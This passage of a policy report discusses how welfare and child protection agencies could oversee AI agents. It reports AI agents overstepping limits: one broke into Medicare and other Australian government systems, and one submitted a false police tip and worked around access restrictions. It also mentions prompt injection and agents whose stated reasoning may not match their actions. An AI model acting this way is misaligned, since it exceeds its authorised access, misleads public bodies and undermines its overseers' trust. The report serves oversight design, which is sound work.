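The more serious one involved Services Australia, which runs Centrelink and Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. The agent got into four Australian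 government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

In a smaller and stranger case, Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

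The Claude model had instructions not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A benefits agency could easily leave a similar gap. For example, an agent instructed never to cancel a payment might still suspend one.

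The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which the model "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This finding is the most relevant to welfare work because handling a claim often requires stopping to wait, such as when an employer has not replied.

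### Months before anyone told the agency

The public bodies learned of both incidents from the companies, almost twelve weeks later:

| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 19 June (Australian time) | 18 July |
| The company found out | By 12 August | 28 September |
| The company told the public body | 10 September | 7 October |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The Philadelphia police called their delay "unacceptable". But the companies did not know about the incidents for up to 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case and for 72 of the 81 days in the police case, so a strict duty to report incidents would have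 shortened only the remaining time.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of what their agents had done, but nobody looked at the relevant entries in time. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of runs, and Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Benefits agencies generally have less technical expertise than either company, so few could expect to do better.

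The Australian government then added a delay of its own. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

A third incident shows how a failure elsewhere could cause a benefits agent to make wrong decisions. In late November, DWP took its online services down after a cyber-attack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack AI-enabled but did not explain what the AI had done, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). Payments continued. But people could not make claims or update their details online, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026). An agent that treated silence as a refusal to cooperate,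 as MiDAS did under a fixed rule, could have suspended benefits for people who could not reply online.

A welfare agency would have one advantage over the Philadelphia police, who had no reason to look for a false tip. Claimants whose payments stop will notice within days, and some will complain. If the agency took as long to find the error as Anthropic took to find the tip, a person paid every fortnight would miss five payments. Other errors would produce no complaint. The woman from the café would probably never learn that an agent had requested her bank records without good reason, or added a note to her file saying she had hidden income.

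## How would an agency oversee AI agents in benefits and child protection?

Some of an AI agent's mistakes will never produce a complaint, so an agency has to decide in advance what the agent may do and check some of its work even when nobody objects.

Singapore, Canada and Australia published guidance on overseeing AI agents in 2026. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, issued the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is for federal departments. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency issued best practice guidance for government agencies, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical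 standard for Australian Government*. None of the three deals specifically with benefits or child protection, so an agency would have to work out how to apply them to a suspended payment or a report of abuse.

### Permission for each type of action

A single case can involve several legal powers, so lawyers need to check each kind of action separately. One section of a statute might let an official demand bank records only if there is reason to suspect an error in that claim. Another might require the official to consider the claimant's circumstances before stopping a payment. Australian software skipped that step when it cancelled the support of 964 jobseekers. General advice that the agency may automate its reviews would not cover either requirement. The Government of Canada also wants lawyers to identify uses that would be inappropriate because nobody could fully undo the agent's actions.

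The agent's computer access should then match the legal answers. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and its own identity so that the organisation can trace its actions. As a rule of thumb, an official should not be able to give an agent more authority than the official has. Withholding a permission is a stronger limit than a written instruction, because an agent may take a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid, as happened with the false police tip.

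Some companies already sort an agent's actions by risk. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes an agent that handles IT requests at the software company Dayos. It resets passwords by itself, and the company audits those actions every two weeks. For moderately serious problems it proposes a fix and waits for approval, and it can't change anyone's access permissions at all. A welfare or child protection agency could adapt the idea like this:

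| Action | What the agent may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agency's own file | Read it | Checks a sample |
| Requesting bank records | Ask, with a reason | Approves each request |
| Writing to a claimant | Send standard letters, draft others | Reads the drafts |
| Correcting an underpayment | Pay up to a set amount | Approves larger sums |
| Cutting a benefit or raising a debt | Propose it | Confirms it before it takes effect |
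| Marking a report about a child as urgent | Alert staff at once | Decides what to do |
| Closing a report, or contacting a family | Nothing | Decides and acts |

A payment can cause trouble for a claimant if the agency later asks for it back. An agency that lets an AI agent correct underpayments should therefore promise not to reclaim money that the agent paid by mistake.

### Tests of whole cases

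A test of single outputs might check whether the agent can read a payslip or add up a month's wages. The agent in the café case could have passed both tests, because its mistake was never looking for the claimant's March report. IMDA recommends testing an agent's entire workflow, including whether it uses the right tools in the right order and seeks approval when it should.

Staff could test an agent on 200 closed cases loaded into a copy of the agency's systems. They would first work out the correct result for each case afresh, because the old decisions contain officials' errors and prejudices. They could then write four variants of each case, changing a fact such as the date of a wage payment, and run each variant five times, for 4,000 runs in total. Ordinary software can compare the final payment with the correct one in every run, while people read the individual steps in a few hundred.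 An agent that reached the right amount after an unjustified search of bank records would fail.

Some of these cases should include deliberate failures, such as an employer who doesn't answer or an online service that is down for a week. The Government of Canada also warns of prompt injection, in which a document contains hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent. In child protection, a parent in a custody dispute could plant such text in a document about the other parent.

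Next, the agent could work on live cases without the power to change anything, while staff decide those cases as usual. The agency could then launch it on a small scale. Rajah & Tann reports that GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, first gave its coding agents only to its own employees and limited them to low-risk systems. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* reports that Australia's cyber security agency and its foreign counterparts also advise organisations to start small and widen an agent's access as trust grows.

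The DTA also requires agencies to confirm, before they go beyond early design or experiments, that their data are good enough for the agent's level of autonomy. Tax records that show when an employer paid a wage, but not when the person earned it, may be good enough for choosing which files to open, but they are not good enough for suspending a benefit.

### Payments continue until a person confirms a cut

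Official guidance tends to ask for human approval when an action is hard to reverse. Restoring a suspended benefit takes one change to a database, but the harm to a claimant who has missed the rent is much harder to reverse. Agencies should judge reversibility by what happens to the claimant, so no cut should take effect until an official has confirmed it.

The Western Australian Government's *ADR 011* (2026) comes close to this rule by requiring explicit human approval for high-impact actions. The federal DTA is less strict because it also accepts "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and step in when needed. Stepping in after the café worker's suspension would be too late. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Insights Integrated Agents* rules out critical decisions without "human expert insight", but officials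 could disagree about whether a one-week suspension is critical.

Continuing to pay benefits during a review costs money. If an agent proposes to stop 5,000 people's benefits in a year, each person receives $400 a week, and each review takes a week, the agency pays out $2 million that it could have withheld. If 80% of the proposals are right, $1.6 million of that is overpaid, some of which the agency can recover later, but 1,000 people keep an income they would otherwise have lost by mistake. Suspected identity theft needs a faster decision because the money may be going to the thief, but an official can still make it the same day.

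The official also needs information the agent did not select. IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear and to leave out long logs. That suits a busy reviewer, but a summary by the agent will omit whatever the agent overlooked. In the café case, the summary might read: "Claimant confirmed receiving $420 in April. No income reported for April." Both sentences are true, but they don't mention the March report. Separate software that the agent can't influence could add the claimant's full reply and all her income reports for the surrounding months, so the official would see the March report at once.

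Waiting for approval can be dangerous in child protection, so an agent should be able to raise an alarm without approval, but not close a report. The Government of Canada gives the example of a service agent that should only draft replies but starts closing cases when demand surges. The software automatically pauses the agent when it tries to close a case. If those cases were reports of abuse, closing them could leave a child in danger without any official knowing. An agent that marks every report as urgent would be useless, so the agency should record how often staff agree with its alarms.

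### Logs that can reconstruct a decision

An official who reviews a case, or a claimant who appeals, needs to know what the agent read and did. The agent's log should contain each record as it stood when the agent read it, each search and its result, the letters and replies, the version of the model and its instructions, and the name of anyone who approved a step. The Government of Canada wants these logs kept in a system that the agent can't change.

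Its advice on what logs should contain needs care in a benefits office. It suggests recording which tool an agent used, when, the type of input and the outcome, but keeping the actual input only when oversight, security or program integrity requires it. This protects privacy, but the log might show only that the agent searched the income reports by date and found nothing. Without the date, nobody could tell that it had searched April but not March. Oversight of benefit decisions requires the full values, with strict limits on who can read them.

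The WA Government also asks for records of each time the controls refused an agent's request. These records are useful because an agent that repeatedly tries a forbidden action may eventually find a way around the restriction.

The DTA suggests capturing the agent's written reasoning as well. This can help a reviewer find a mistake, but an agent's explanation may not match what it did. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A claimant's appeal should therefore depend on the recorded actions and documents, with the agent's explanation as supporting material at most.

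### How many people do the checks need?

If an agent handles 100,000 cases a year and an official spends ten minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 16,700 hours, or ten staff-years. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agents' work "impractical at scale", but a large benefits programme could afford ten staff-years. At $100,000 per staff-year, each review would cost $10, whereas Robodebt wrongly claimed about $4,100 per person. The better objection is that an official can read the agent's account in ten minutes but often needs longer to find what it missed.

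Random sampling lets staff examine fewer cases more carefully. If 598 randomly chosen cases contain no error, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. At a rate of exactly 0.5%, each case has a 99.5% chance of being right, and the chance that all 598 are right is:

*0.995⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05*

An error rate above 0.5% would make a clean sample even less likely. But 0.5% of 100,000 decisions is 500, so a clean sample is still consistent with up to 500 wrong decisions. If the sample contained three errors, the upper limit would rise to about 1.3%, or 1,300 decisions. These limits assume that reviewers notice every error in the files they read. If they notice only half, a clean sample is consistent with up to 1,000 wrong decisions.

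An overall sample also gives little information about the most harmful decisions. If the agent proposes cuts in 5,000 of the 100,000 cases, only about 30 of them will be in the sample. Even if all 30 are right, almost one in ten of the 5,000 could be wrong.

Random samples can also miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose that 200 of the 100,000 claimants receive their benefit through a relative who manages their money, and the agent mistakes every transfer from the relative for undeclared income. It gets all 200 cases wrong, but the overall error rate is only 0.2%. The sample will contain one or two of these people on average, and it has a 30% chance of containing none. If one appears, the error may look like an isolated slip.

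The remedy is to sample such groups separately. They might include people with irregular earnings, handwritten documents or an interpreter. If 59 files from one group contain no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the group's error rate is below 5%. The agency can't sample a group that nobody has thought of, and Amsterdam's team did not think to check parents. Welfare advisers and complaints can help the agency identify groups to check. The Government of Canada also recommends checking whether outcomes differ across groups.

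Suppose staff spend an hour redoing each sampled case from the original records and half an hour on each proposed cut, searching the file and, if necessary, calling the claimant.

| Check | Cases | Hours | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 598 | 598 | 0.36 |
| Ten groups, 59 cases each | 590 | 590 | 0.35 |
| Every proposed cut | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6,188 | 3,688 | 2.2 |

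This takes less than a quarter of the staff time needed to read every case for ten minutes, and most of that time goes to decisions that could leave someone without money. The total depends on how many cuts the agent proposes. Confirming 30,000 cuts would alone take nine staff-years.

The agency should therefore limit the agent's pace to what its reviewers can check. One full-time reviewer can examine about 64 proposed cuts a week, so an office with two reviewers should stop the agent at 128 a week. Robodebt sent out notices far faster than staff could have checked them. The Government of Canada asks departments to plan how much oversight an agent needs, who will pay for it, and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue. It also recommends having experts do some of the agent's tasks by hand. Officials who only approve an agent's work may forget how to do it themselves, and the samples would also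 help them keep that skill.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Every agent needs a shutdown control that it cannot affect. The Government of Canada wants each agent to have a "kill switch" outside it, a named person responsible for it, and an automatic pause or transfer when that person leaves. The responsible official also needs a written rule for when to step in, such as stopping all proposed benefit cuts if more than two in a sample of 60 are wrong.

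Stopping the agent does not restore anyone's benefit. The DTA recommends returning the system to its "last known safe state", which works for software but not for a benefits office. Going back to last month's database would erase the genuine changes that staff and claimants had made since then. Letters would already have gone out, and debt collectors would still not know that a debt was false.

The agency has to reverse the agent's actions case by case, and the logs should make this possible. There may be no single faulty rule to search for, so staff need to search by action, such as every suspension since 3 May that followed a claimant's reply. They can restore those payments, pay the arrears, and correct the information sent to other bodies before examining each case in detail.

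Before launch, staff should practise this on 1,000 test cases in a copy of the system. The Government of Canada suggests measuring the time to pause the agent, the time to fix the problem and the number of affected cases. A successful exercise would end with the right amount in each account and an accurate letter to each person.

The DTA's rules for permanently shutting down an agent cover computing resources, and include removing or repurposing logs unique to the agent. As long as an agency can reclaim money because of a decision, it should keep any log that explains that decision. Robodebt went back five years and MiDAS went back six.

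Someone must also do the work while the agent is off. If a case takes an hour by hand, 100,000 cases a year would need about 60 full-time staff, far more than the two or so who check the agent. The agency should decide in advance which work can wait. Routine reviews of existing claims could stop for a month with little harm, but new claims and reports about children could not.

### What the contract must secure

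Most agencies will buy an agent, or at least the model behind it, and will need permission to see the supplier's records. IMDA advises organisations to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract. It also advises them to consider another product, or give the agent less access, if a product does not log the agent's actions and access. An agency that wants to perform the checks above needs more specific contract terms. Britain's Government Digital Service planned to update its guidance on buying AI in April 2026.

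First, the supplier should send the logs daily, in a readable form, to storage that the agency controls. Otherwise the agency could lose the evidence for its decisions when the contract ends or the supplier goes bankrupt.

The contract could require the supplier to notify a staffed contact point within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting an incident. It should also require the supplier to search its records regularly for unauthorised actions on the agency's systems, because the supplier can't report incidents it hasn't noticed, as the Medicare and Philadelphia delays showed.

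A new version of a model can behave differently even if the agency changes nothing. The supplier should give 30 days' notice and keep the old version running while the agency repeats its 4,000 test runs. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so the agency could let the updated agent draft but not act until it passes the tests. The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for American state and local agencies, includes review paths for different types of change.

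How an agency pays its supplier also matters, because a supplier that earns a fee for each closed case, or a share of recovered money, profits when its agent closes cases too quickly or finds debts that don't exist.

### Agents that check files and help claimants

The precautions so far guard against an agent's errors, but an agent could also help find errors. Staff can redo 598 cases, but an agent could check all 100,000, including for money that the agency owes people. Underpayments are common enough to be worth looking for, as the almost 6,000 upward corrections by Dutch officials showed. After a successful appeal, an agent could search old files for the same mistake.

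There is little evidence that agents do this well in welfare offices. The DTA (2026) expects them to gather information for compliance reviews and applications, but reports no results. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), in *Governing with agentic AI*, believes agents could bring real value to public services, but warns that their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

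An agent that checks another agent may share its faults, since different companies' models often fail on the same questions. Suppose the first agent makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 cases and the second can catch 90% of errors. If their faults are unrelated, 200 errors remain. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the second agent misses those 1,000 and a tenth of the rest, so 1,100 remain. The DTA suggests letting agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning, but that check is even more likely to repeat the original misunderstanding.

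An agency can test a checking agent by giving it files in which staff have already found errors and counting how many it catches. The agency should use simpler tools where they work. Ordinary software can recalculate a benefit from fortnightly wages without interpreting anything, so it is unlikely to repeat an agent's misreading. A second agent is still useful for finding suspicious cases, but its approval is a poor reason to skip human checks of sampled cases.

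Agents could also work for claimants. *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* (Downs) describes the British government's work on agents that would carry out tasks for people with their permission, and compares these agents to charity workers who help with legal or financial problems. Britain also planned to work with Anthropic to pilot an optional assistant for job seekers in 2026 (techUK, 2026). Its first purpose is employment advice, which is easier than challenging the government's own decisions.

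AI agents could make a large difference by helping people appeal, because most affected claimants in Michigan never contested findings that the agency later reversed. An agent could explain a notice, find the relevant payslips and draft the appeal before the deadline. But claimants would need to trust that nothing they told it would reach fraud investigators, which is a good reason for a legal aid organisation to run it instead of the agency. More appeals would also require more people to decide them, and claimants would gain little if the agency used another AI agent to reject the extra appeals.

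A randomised trial could show whether such help works. A legal aid organisation could offer the assistant to half the people whose benefits an agency cuts, and compare how many in each group appeal, how many win, and how long they go without money.
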